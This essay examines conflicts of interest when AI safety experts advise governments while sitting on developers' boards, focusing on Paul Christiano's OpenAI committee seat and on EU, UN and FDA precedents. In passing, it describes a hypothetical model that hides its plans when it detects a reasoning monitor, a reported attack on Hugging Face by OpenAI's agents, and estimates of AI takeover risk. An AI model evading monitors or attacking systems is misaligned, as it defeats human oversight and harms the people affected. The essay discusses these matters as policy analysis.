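The last conflict is between an overseer and the organisation overseen. Someone who checks an organisation's work while belonging to it may become slower to see its faults, without breaking any duty or even noticing the change. Alexander Mackenzie had this kind of worry in 1869 about Parliament's control over the provincial assemblies. CAISI can't give OpenAI orders, but its tests provide a second opinion on OpenAI's models, which is worth less if it comes from someone inside OpenAI.

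### What each role demands

Company directors have fiduciary duties, which are the legal duties of a person trusted to look after someone else's affairs. The two main ones in American law are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation, and not for themselves or a third party. Confidentiality follows from loyalty, so a director generally can't pass board papers to an outsider just because the outsider would find them useful.

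In an ordinary company, directors' duty of loyalty mostly means working for the shareholders' benefit. A nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose, which the OpenAI Foundation gives as "ensuring AI benefits all of humanity". A Foundation director who votes to delay a profitable model because it is dangerous is therefore fulfilling that duty. Such a director would have much less of a conflict when advising the government on AI than a drug company's director would have when advising it on drugs.

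The Foundation's purpose of benefiting humanity doesn't entirely remove the problem of divided loyalty. Its stake in OpenAI gives even a high-minded director a reason to care about the company's value, and people can disagree about how to serve such a broad purpose. Suppose CAISI wanted three more months to test a model that is very good at finding security flaws, while OpenAI's committee thought that releasing it sooner would help people fix those flaws. Both would sincerely want to protect the public, but someone who served both would still have to choose between them.

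Christiano's observer seat on the for-profit company's board probably adds only a promise of confidentiality, on terms that aren't public.

A government adviser has a duty to give the government honest advice and keep its secrets. But advisers generally don't have to hand over everything they learn in their other jobs, and few experts with other jobs would become advisers if they did.

On most days, then, a person can perform both sets of duties without trouble. The duties conflict only over information that the company wants to keep private and the government would want to know.

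### A dangerous result learned in confidence

Suppose OpenAI's safety committee receives a confidential internal report about an unreleased model. In tests, the model has learned to recognise when a monitor is reading its reasoning, and it hides its plans only then. One committee member also advises CAISI, which does not know about the behaviour and is drafting a guideline that recommends this type of monitoring.

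As a director, this person can ask for more tests, vote to halt the release, and press the company to inform CAISI. The conflict disappears if the company agrees, because its own staff can then send the result, or if a law requires the company to report the behaviour.

The case is harder when the company wants to wait, perhaps because the result is preliminary or the details would help attackers, and most of the committee agrees. The director could accept the decision, keep arguing, or resign. Emailing the report to a colleague at CAISI would probably breach the duty of confidentiality, unless a whistleblower law protected the disclosure. Many such laws protect employees and may not cover directors, so a director would be wise to talk to a lawyer first. The director might argue, perhaps correctly, that informing the government serves the Foundation's purpose, but a board makes that kind of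 decision together, and a member who lost the vote can't normally make it alone.

On the government side, a recusal like Christiano's works well at first. The director has no official work involving OpenAI's models, so nobody at CAISI should be asking the director about them.

The trouble starts on Wednesday, when a CAISI colleague asks whether the guideline should rely on reading models' reasoning. The question isn't about any particular company. The director could cite published research that casts doubt on the method, but they now have a much better reason that they can't mention. Saying the method is probably fine would be dishonest, but arguing against it with unusual conviction or leaving the discussion halfway through could reveal the secret.

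The only safe course is for the director to take no part in the guideline from the start. The same would apply to any guideline on a problem that OpenAI's committee might discuss, which for an alignment researcher includes most of the guidelines worth writing.

Making the director give up one of the posts would have spared them an awkward conversation and spared CAISI some incomplete advice, but it would not have gotten the government the information. If the director had left CAISI before that Monday, the report would still have been confidential and CAISI still wouldn't have known about it, because the director's duty to the Foundation is the same with or without a government post.

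Dual service does add one danger of its own. Officials who know their adviser sits on OpenAI's committee may assume they would hear about any serious problem. They wouldn't, so CAISI's staff would need to understand that the adviser's silence isn't evidence either way.

### Do outside ties change advice?

The conflict between overseer and overseen is harder to reason about in the abstract because it depends on how people behave. The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs. Many members have financial ties to the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) or to its competitors, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently.

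A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and four colleagues, posted on the advocacy group Public Citizen's site as *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. The FDA had begun to require fuller disclosure of interests at meetings about specific products in January 2002. About 28% of the members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, most often a consulting arrangement, a contract or grant, or an investment, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves.

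Voters with any conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) quotes the researchers' comment that "such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury". But when they compared whole meetings, they found no clear relationship between conflicts and votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

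Lurie's team, prominent critics of the FDA, and the agency's supporters drew opposite lessons from the study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the supporters praised it as proof that the agency's conflict rules were working.

Members with ties to a competitor were slightly more likely to vote for the drug, even though their financial interest, if anything, favored voting against it. That looks more like a generally friendly attitude to the industry than an attempt to protect their own money, though the effect was weak.

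*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a larger study, separated the types of financial tie. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The table compares members who had ties with members who had none, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated here from the published odds ratios and p-values.

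| Member's ties | Odds ratio for voting in the sponsor's favour | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

According to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest*, committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, while those with ties only to the sponsor had a 63% chance. Applying the odds ratio for the sponsor's own advisers to the same 52% baseline gives a chance of about 84%. Owning part of the sponsor, or giving paid talks only for the sponsor, were also associated with more favourable votes (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016).

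The result for advisory boards is the most relevant here, since a seat on such a board is the closest thing in the study to a seat on a developer's safety board. It is also the least precise, ranging from a modest effect to a very large one, because only 14% of the reported interests involved an advisory board or steering committee.

Pham-Kanter concluded that the bias appears among members tied exclusively to the sponsor and not among those tied to several firms, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. A difference is plausible, because someone who consults for five companies can risk annoying one of them, and a favour to one might hurt another. If it were true of AI, an expert with links to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be a safer adviser than one with links to OpenAI alone, and a rule that counted ties would treat the safer adviser as the riskier one. But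 the two groups' ranges overlap a great deal, and the difference between their odds ratios is far from statistically significant in a rough comparison, so it would be unwise to build a rule on it.

Neither study shows that the ties caused the votes. A company may well invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and those people would have voted for it anyway. OpenAI, too, could choose directors whose opinions it finds acceptable. Whether the ties cause the bias matters little to a government that wants independent advice, because the adviser leans towards the company either way. But it matters a lot to whether a ban would work, since forcing a sympathetic expert to leave a company's board wouldn't make that expert less sympathetic.

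Both studies mostly concern direct financial ties, whereas Christiano's main tie is a seat on a nonprofit's board. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines ties closer to his. FDA committees include a few members who represent patients or consumers, and many of them help run advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. At 38% of the 234 voting meetings studied between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these members was active in such a group. At about 11% of the meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

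Kanter and Mankowitz counted unpaid roles. About half of the patient representatives with an affiliation held leadership roles in their organisation, such as founder or board member. These links often went undisclosed at the meetings. The FDA's draft guidance treats them as a problem of appearances that doesn't require recusal, and the agency has never published the permissions it gives in such cases. The study measured how common the links are, but not whether they changed any votes. Still, it shows that a rule written for consulting fees can easily miss influence that comes through a charity. OpenAI's case is more extreme in one way, because the Foundation controls and partly owns the company, while a patient group only receives donations.

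### How far drug votes resemble AI advice

The two cases are most alike in that a government needs outside experts to judge products worth a great deal of money, and the people who know most about those products have often worked with the companies that make them.

But a drug committee answers a fairly narrow question about a finished set of trial results, and each member casts a recorded vote. An adviser at CAISI might spend a month on the wording of a guideline. If the adviser's outside role led them to drop an inconvenient recommendation, researchers could not count the omission later. Bias in AI advice could be larger or smaller than in drug votes, but it would be much harder to detect.

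The size of the group also matters. Lurie's team found that conflicted members never changed the majority, which is reassuring about committees but less so about a single technical adviser whom nobody can outvote. A government advisory panel with a dozen members is better protected against one member's conflict of interest than an agency that relies on one or two specialists.

A director is also more closely tied to an organisation than a member of a drug company's advisory board, who typically owes it only what a contract requires, so divided loyalty could be a stronger concern in the AI case. But a drug company usually pays its advisers, while Christiano has said he owns no OpenAI equity. He may or may not receive a fee as a director.

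The biggest difference is that Christiano has promised to recuse himself from the kind of decision examined in these studies, where FDA members voted on their own sponsor's drug. The studies are therefore a good argument for that promise, but they are less relevant to the general advice he could still give, where no single product is at stake.

### The case for serving both

The main argument for dual service is that there are few people to choose from. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the FDA's committees, argues that ties to industry may go together with expertise. If so, excluding everyone with a tie makes a panel both less biased and less competent, and the net effect depends on which change is larger. The paper proposes using members' votes to estimate each member's skill and bias separately.

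The FDA has openly traded some independence for expertise by regularly granting waivers to committee members with conflicts of interest, as *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes. Drug committees can draw on thousands of cardiologists, but very few people have both led alignment research at a frontier developer and tested frontier models for a government.

OpenAI relied on this argument when it announced Christiano's appointment, emphasising his government experience under two administrations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said that Christiano's work on "frontier AI safety and standards in government" would strengthen the committee's oversight. The OpenAI Foundation also called him an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A company is not a neutral judge of its own director's independence, but his record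 fits the description reasonably well.

However, Christiano's experience is an argument for having someone who once worked in government, not for having him work there at the same time. An expert who left CAISI just before joining OpenAI would bring the same knowledge to the committee.

Serving on both bodies at once has to offer some extra benefit, and the best candidate is that the member can regularly share general knowledge between them. Someone who sees how a developer makes safety decisions will notice when a proposed government guideline requires a test that nobody can run. They can also tell the developer's safety board which risks it has been ignoring, because they see what worries the government. Neither kind of help requires anyone to disclose a secret.

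Because of recusal, CAISI gets an adviser who must avoid its most important work, while OpenAI's committee gets a member who can take part in everything. The public might still benefit overall if his presence makes OpenAI safer, and a safety director's duty to a public mission makes that more likely than with an ordinary company director. But the government bears most of the loss, in advice it doesn't receive, and any benefit to the public comes mainly through the company.

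### What critics said about Christiano's appointment

Some of the sharpest criticism came from other people who work on AI safety, who were more concerned about OpenAI than about his government post. One researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI gave up membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, over the appointment. This critic thought that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that fixing this starts with people describing those companies honestly. In the critic's view, a respected researcher who joins a company's board has in effect agreed not to do that.

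A director can become less frank in public without being threatened. Someone who wants to persuade colleagues in a meeting has good reason not to embarrass them in public the week before. Each tactful choice may be sensible on its own, but after a few years, and without anyone lying, the public may have lost a frank witness.

According to readers of his September statement, Christiano acknowledged softening its tone because he was a director. This is unusually direct evidence for the critics' claim, and he deserves credit for disclosing it. Readers disagreed about how much it mattered. One found the statement starker than his earlier writing, and thought the growing danger had sharpened his tone more than the board seat had softened it.

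An older concern was the standard departure agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company. When a reader asked about it after the September announcement, he confirmed that he had signed it and said he had not addressed it publicly before. He added that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still had none, and that he disagreed with some of the critics' analysis of what the agreement meant.

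OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from these promises, about a month after Christiano's move into government became public. Such a clause probably could never have restricted what a federal employee said in an official capacity. Even so, an outsider comparing his public comments on OpenAI with his comments on other developers would have wanted to know about the clause. A ban on holding two posts at once would not have helped, because the agreement came from a job he had left three years earlier.

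Other commenters defended the appointment. One suggested that some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and argue from inside, losing their public voice, while others stay independent. This commenter thought Christiano had already given up much of his public voice by joining the government, so he might as well join OpenAI too. Another, who considers technical work for OpenAI unethical, thought a seat on its safety committee was defensible and trusted Christiano to resign publicly if necessary.

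The division of labour is a decent answer as long as enough people stay independent. But some of the same commenters struggled to name an independent researcher who shares Christiano's general outlook and writes as much as he used to. If government work also makes people say less in public, the two roles have more in common than the idea of divided loyalty suggests, because a person who holds both may be discreet on behalf of each.

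### What Christiano said in November

Christiano's podcast interview with Patel, two months after he joined the board, is some evidence against the critics' prediction. Speaking as a private citizen, he said of developers' work on their training algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." He argued that if developers built something dangerous and then slowed down, a rival could steal the methods and carry on without them.

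According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing the problem would take months, possibly up to a year. This was a very expensive suggestion for an OpenAI director to make, because the company's value depends on improving its models.

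His estimates of the danger had also risen. In September he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, figures he called a rough guide to his beliefs. In November he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the message in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

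This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a board seat silences a researcher. It doesn't rule out that affiliation softens what people say, because nobody knows what Christiano would have said without the seat. He had new reasons for alarm, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and he might have sounded even more worried if he had been independent.

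The target of his criticism also matters, because OpenAI can more easily tolerate a call for every developer to stop than a call for OpenAI to stop alone. A halt by every developer would leave the company no worse off against its competitors. Some of OpenAI's leaders had already voiced related fears. In September, Christiano had praised a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers of AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

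He was more careful about his colleagues. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't say where anyone stood. This is roughly what you would expect from a director with a duty of confidentiality, who can share opinions about the industry quite freely while keeping quiet about what happens in the boardroom.

The hardest test of his independence would come if OpenAI's committee approved a model for release over his objection. He could still warn about AI in general, but he might not be able to tell anyone how he had voted. People outside the company would then have no way to know whether he had supported the release or opposed it.

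## What do government AI panels already require of their members?

The rules vary widely. The EU's scientific panel on AI would probably reject a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The UN's panel could accept the same person as long as they disclosed their committee seat, and it already includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some other panels include company executives because governments want to hear from the industry.

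### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel has 60 members and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose them after an open call and announced the result in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for an employer or a country. Most are academics, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

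This panel has more influence than most advisory bodies. If a majority of its 60 members agree, it can formally alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to a danger that might affect the whole EU. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the office to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel supports the request. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. None of this binds a developer, but a member might see a company's confidential data or help start an investigation. It would be a serious problem if that member also helped run one of the company's competitors.

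*Article 68* of the AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of every "provider". A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds that an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term, "which could affect their independence". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to meet this test from the day they applied.

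The call also required applicants to fill in a disclosure form listing jobs, consulting and unpaid posts from the past five years at any organisation with an interest in the panel's work. They had to say whether they had taken part in such an organisation's internal decisions or voted as a member of one of its scientific advisory bodies. They also had to declare current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 or carrying at least 5% of the votes, and any relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints, and members must update them when their circumstances change.

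The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the panel's secretariat, which looks for conflicts of interest. The AI Office also checks applications against public information and can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. It therefore judges the independence of experts whose help it needs. If it is short of experts, it has some reason to be lenient, as the US Food and Drug Administration has often been with its waivers, although publishing the declarations makes leniency harder to hide.

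### Would a safety board seat disqualify someone?

None of the EU texts mentions a seat on a developer's safety board, so how they applied to someone in Christiano's position would depend on how the Commission interpreted their more general wording.

Christiano is not an OpenAI employee, but he might have a contract with the company, such as the confidentiality agreement that directors and board observers often sign. But he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and the provider is presumably OpenAI Group PBC. If he signed papers only with the Foundation, he could argue that he has no contract with a provider.

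He could also argue that the regulation defines independence as having no such job or contract, so he qualified. That argument would probably fail, because a regulation made under the AI Act can't weaken the Act itself, and Article 68 requires independence without saying that only employees and contractors lack it. It would be very strange to call a person independent of OpenAI while he was voting on whether OpenAI could release a model. He would also find it hard to present the Foundation as a separate matter, because the disclosure form's question about internal decisions covers nonprofits.

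A "yes" on the form doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The guidance seems to leave room for the Commission to have accepted Christiano on condition that he avoided OpenAI matters, much as CAISI apparently did. But recusal only keeps a member away from particular tasks and doesn't make them independent of OpenAI, so the most likely result is rejection, or dismissal if someone took the OpenAI seat while already on the panel.

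Oddly, the wording about contracts can make it easier to exclude people who have far less power over a developer. If a developer pays an outside expert a small fee to sit on a safety committee that can only give advice, that expert has a contract with a provider, so the case for exclusion is simple. It takes a longer argument to exclude an unpaid Foundation director who can help to halt a release.

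Read literally, the rule might also cover people who raise no concern. A university that offers its own chatbot to the public could be a provider, and its professors are its employees. The Act's exemption for AI built purely for research narrows the rule, but the phrase about ties that "could affect their independence" probably has to narrow it further. Otherwise a panel made up mostly of academics would be hard to fill.

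Past ties are easier to classify. Former employees and board members have to declare them, but the rules don't set a waiting period, so someone could resign from a safety board and apply the next day. Miles Brundage, a current member, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release. Neither tie appears to break the rules. An evaluator's business with a developer could matter as much as a personal contract, but the ban on contracts covers only the expert's own.

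### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General picked 40 people from more than 2,600 applications, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They mainly write an annual report that summarises research on AI without recommending policies, and they can also write short briefs on particular subjects.

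The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so once appointed. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and employees of the UN system can't be members.

There is no similar bar on employees of AI companies. In principle, two OpenAI employees could sit on the panel together, while a statistician at a UN agency could not join it. The bar on UN employees therefore does much more to keep the panel independent of the UN, which set it up, than of the companies it writes about.

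Several of the panel's members work for companies that develop AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes Joëlle Barral as a research leader at Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel as a research director at Meta. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models.

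All members serve in a personal capacity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeated this in the disclaimer to its preliminary report, adding that members don't represent any government or organisation. But they still draw a salary from an employer that might dislike their conclusions. A developer's employee probably has more to lose by annoying the company than an unpaid director does.

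| Question | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The European Commission | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Which ties are barred? | Jobs and contracts with an AI provider, and probably other ties that prevent independence | Jobs in the UN system |
| What must members disclose? | Jobs, posts, research funding, shares, patents, public positions and family interests | All interests that could affect impartiality |
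| Must the declarations be public? | Yes | The resolution doesn't require it |
| Who enforces the rules? | The AI Office, which can restrict or dismiss members | The resolution names nobody |
| Could an OpenAI safety committee member join? | Probably not | Yes, after disclosing the seat |

The UN's rules are weakest in the last three rows. Members have to disclose their interests, but the resolution doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is serious, when a member should stand aside, or how a member can be removed. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, the UN's expert bodies on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides the body's procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest.

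A dispute at the appointment vote shows why it would help to have someone in charge of conflicts of interest. Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee, Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, which reportedly included managing a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). His title at Sberbank is managing director of "Human-Centric AI", which sounds much more junior than running the bank. A conflicts committee could have established what he did there and whether it mattered. Instead, Ukraine abstained, and the Assembly appointed him with everyone else.

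Some of this looseness is defensible. The UN panel mostly summarises existing research, and it cannot demand a company's secrets or start an investigation. With 40 members, no single employer should have much influence over a broad annual report.

The defence weakened on 21 September 2026, when the panel published its first brief, which covered the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Because the panel was assessing one company's accident, its members' employers mattered much more.

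Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft received a roughly 27% stake in OpenAI's for-profit company in the 2025 restructuring. In the United States, section 208 would generally keep a government adviser employed by Microsoft out of matters affecting that stake, but the UN resolution has no equivalent rule. There is no evidence that any of these members slanted the brief, but outsiders have very little to check under the panel's rules.

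### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

In July, before the brief came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence. The panel had named its donors, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. But it had not published the amounts donated, any conditions on the donations, or members' declarations of interest.

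The General Assembly encouraged donors to support the panel through contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names without amounts seems to provide only limited transparency.

Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with three other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues preferred the European agency's fully public approach for AI. They also favored a conflicts committee, recusal rules and pooled funding, which would prevent any government's money from being matched to a particular report.

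The critique cautioned that missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. It also disclosed that Dignum, a co-author, had belonged to the UN body that first recommended creating the panel, and its publisher disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network. The critique therefore gave readers more information about its authors' possible conflicts of interest than the panel's report gave about those of its 40 members.

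The critics also worried about government influence. States approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and the critics couldn't tell whether the AI panel's work would go through a similar process. The UN has a reasonable answer in its *FAQ*, which states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. If the panel operates this way, it is freer from government influence than the climate panel, though its rules on private interests are weaker.

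The dispute sharpened four days after the Hugging Face brief. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a significant concession for a panel with "independent" in its name, though it does not show that the panel's advice was biased.

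Ahmed's allegation differs from the Christiano case because it concerns funders. Suppose a foundation pays for a panel member's research and also once gave money to OpenAI. The member might avoid conclusions that would upset the foundation. But unlike a safety committee member, even an unpaid one, the panel member owes OpenAI no duty, doesn't see its confidential test results and has no vote on its releases.

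The kind of funder also matters. A funder that owns shares in a developer gains when the developer's value rises, while one that gave a grant to a nonprofit laboratory years ago may gain nothing and might even regret the gift. A declaration with only the words "funded by a donor to OpenAI" doesn't distinguish between them.

The two problems also have different remedies. The UN could deal with much of the funding problem by pooling the money and publishing the amounts and conditions. Those steps wouldn't help with a director's duty of loyalty, for which the options are recusal or resignation. A ban on safety board seats, in turn, wouldn't have changed anything in Ahmed's headline.

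It is hard to tell from the brief whether anyone's ties affected it. It warns the world about OpenAI's agents, which doesn't look like a favour to OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief nevertheless helped developers by treating the attack mainly as a failure of AI alignment. They thought this moved the blame from the company to its model and made the technology sound more impressive.

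That criticism is only partly fair. The same article quotes the panel attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it acknowledges that the brief discusses legal liability. Many researchers with no tie to a developer share the panel's concern about loss of control. But two groups of readers have disagreed about whom the brief favours, so studying the text is unlikely to settle the matter. Published declarations would at least let people argue about the members' actual interests.

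### Panels that seat industry on purpose

Some panels appoint people because of their ties to a company. The EU also has one of these, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time as its independent scientific panel. The forum passes on views from industry, civil society and academia, so a developer's director who could not join the scientific panel might still be heard there. This division seems sensible because officials can ask one group for technical judgement and the other for the industry's opinion, and know which they are getting.

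In April 2024, the US homeland security secretary chose 22 people for a Homeland Security board to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. The members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials.

That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, which suggested responsibilities for AI developers, among others. Executives on the board had therefore helped write advice on how their own companies should behave. This would be alarming if the framework were binding, but it is easier to accept in a voluntary one because companies are more likely to follow advice they helped write. They also have good reason to keep that advice undemanding.

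The board lasted less than nine months. In January 2025, at the start of the Trump administration, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. When a panel exists at a secretary's discretion, a new secretary can end it, along with any ethics rules it had.

President Trump's science council, which is due to report on AI risks, now also has members from the AI industry. Those he named in March 2026 include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board, so his tie to a developer is far stronger than Christiano's tie to OpenAI. Whether section 208 restricts him depends on the terms of his appointment.

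Zuckerberg's stake in Meta is obvious. The UN causes more confusion by putting company employees on a panel of "independent experts" and asking readers to ignore their employers. If governments want industry's knowledge, it would be more honest to seat those people as industry representatives.

### Two British cases

Britain has tried managing an expert's interests through an individual agreement. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. The agreement, which the government published, required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

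Selling shares is a fairly clean solution. Once Hogarth had sold his shares in a developer, he could not lose money on them if it got a harsh test result. Interests held through an investment fund are usually harder to deal with, because an individual partner can't simply sell the fund's companies. Ordinarily, the partner declares these interests and stays out of decisions that affect them.

Because a safety board seat can't be sold, the equivalent of selling shares is to resign, as Christiano did from Anthropic's trust in 2024. If a rule as strict as the one for Hogarth's shares had applied to board seats in 2026, Christiano would have had to choose between a role at OpenAI and one in government.

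The other case, examined in Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), is that of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist with several British public appointments. Bengio chaired an international report on AI safety for the British government. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute he founded in Quebec. The first reason it gave was his "unique relationship" with the report as chair. He later joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds alignment research, including a project he leads.

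Kahl's complaint is that officials might handle each of these appointments correctly without anybody checking how they fit together. Kahl doesn't claim that any of them was improper. The point is a good one, because most disclosure systems are designed to find what might interfere with a single post, and nobody is responsible for reviewing the whole list of a person's posts.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's AI panel and belongs to the EU's. On 9 October 2026, less than three weeks after the UN panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the EU panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. If European officials had asked their panel for a second opinion on the UN's conclusions, one of its 60 experts would already have helped lead the UN's work. He would have had some reason to want the two panels to agree, much like the San Diego committee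 member who would have overseen the same audits twice.

Neither panel's rules prevent a member from sitting on the other, although the UN requires its members to disclose professional interests and the EU's form includes a question about unpaid posts. One member in 60 is unlikely to decide anything, and Bengio's knowledge of the incident was presumably useful.

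## What would a ban cost, and what could be used in its place?

The drawbacks of a ban depend mostly on how many people it covers. If a government turned away everyone with a tie to an AI developer, it would lose many of the people who understand frontier models best. A ban on testing models for a government while sitting on a board that can halt a developer's releases would affect very few people, most of whom would already have to stand aside from some of that testing. The United States has restricted certain pairs of roles outside elected politics before, with mixed results.

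### The EPA's ban on its own grant recipients

In October 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that nobody "currently in receipt of EPA grants" could sit on its advisory committees. The ban mainly affected university scientists.

The EPA presented the ban as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. Scientific organisations didn't believe this. Legal Planet's *A small bit of good news for the role of science* (2020) quotes Rush Holt, the head of a large American scientific society, who called the policy "motivated by politics". According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, Scott Pruitt, who then ran the EPA, wanted to remove what he and others saw as a bias towards regulation. The EPA didn't impose a similar ban on scientists paid by the industries it regulates, which made the official reason harder to believe.

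Harvard Law School's *Courts strike down EPA advisory committee directive* (2020) explains the harm the ban did. Competition for EPA grants is fierce, so the winners tend to be leaders in their fields. The agency also directs its grants towards new environmental problems, so the recipients become experts on the specialised questions its committees are likely to discuss. Under the ban, some members lost their seats and others gave up their grants. AI has a similar problem, because the qualities that make someone useful to a government also make them attractive to a developer.

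Opponents sued in three places. Trial courts in Washington and Massachusetts ruled that they could not review the policy, but appeals courts overturned both decisions in 2020. Judge Denise Cote in New York was the first to rule on whether the policy itself was lawful. She ruled in *Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2020) that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a government decision without adequate reasons. The EPA asked to keep the policy in force while it looked for a better justification, but Cote refused and threw the policy out in April. The Hill's *Court says EPA erred in blocking agency grantees from serving* quotes the finding that the agency had given no reason "for changing its longstanding practice" of letting grant recipients serve.

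The appeals court in Washington objected more specifically that the EPA had not considered how the ban would affect its legal duties to use good science. The court wrote that the agency had therefore "failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", as E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’* reports.

These courts faulted the EPA's reasoning but did not say that such a ban could never be lawful. The agency decided not to appeal but left open the possibility of trying again, though only through an ethics regulation approved by the Office of Government Ethics, according to Science (2020). An American agency that wanted to ban dual roles in AI would be wise to start with such a regulation and to explain in writing how it would replace the expertise it lost.

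Winning in court didn't undo all the damage, either. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, the New York ruling did not require the EPA to reopen any committee's membership. Scientists who had lost their seats had no automatic right to get them back.

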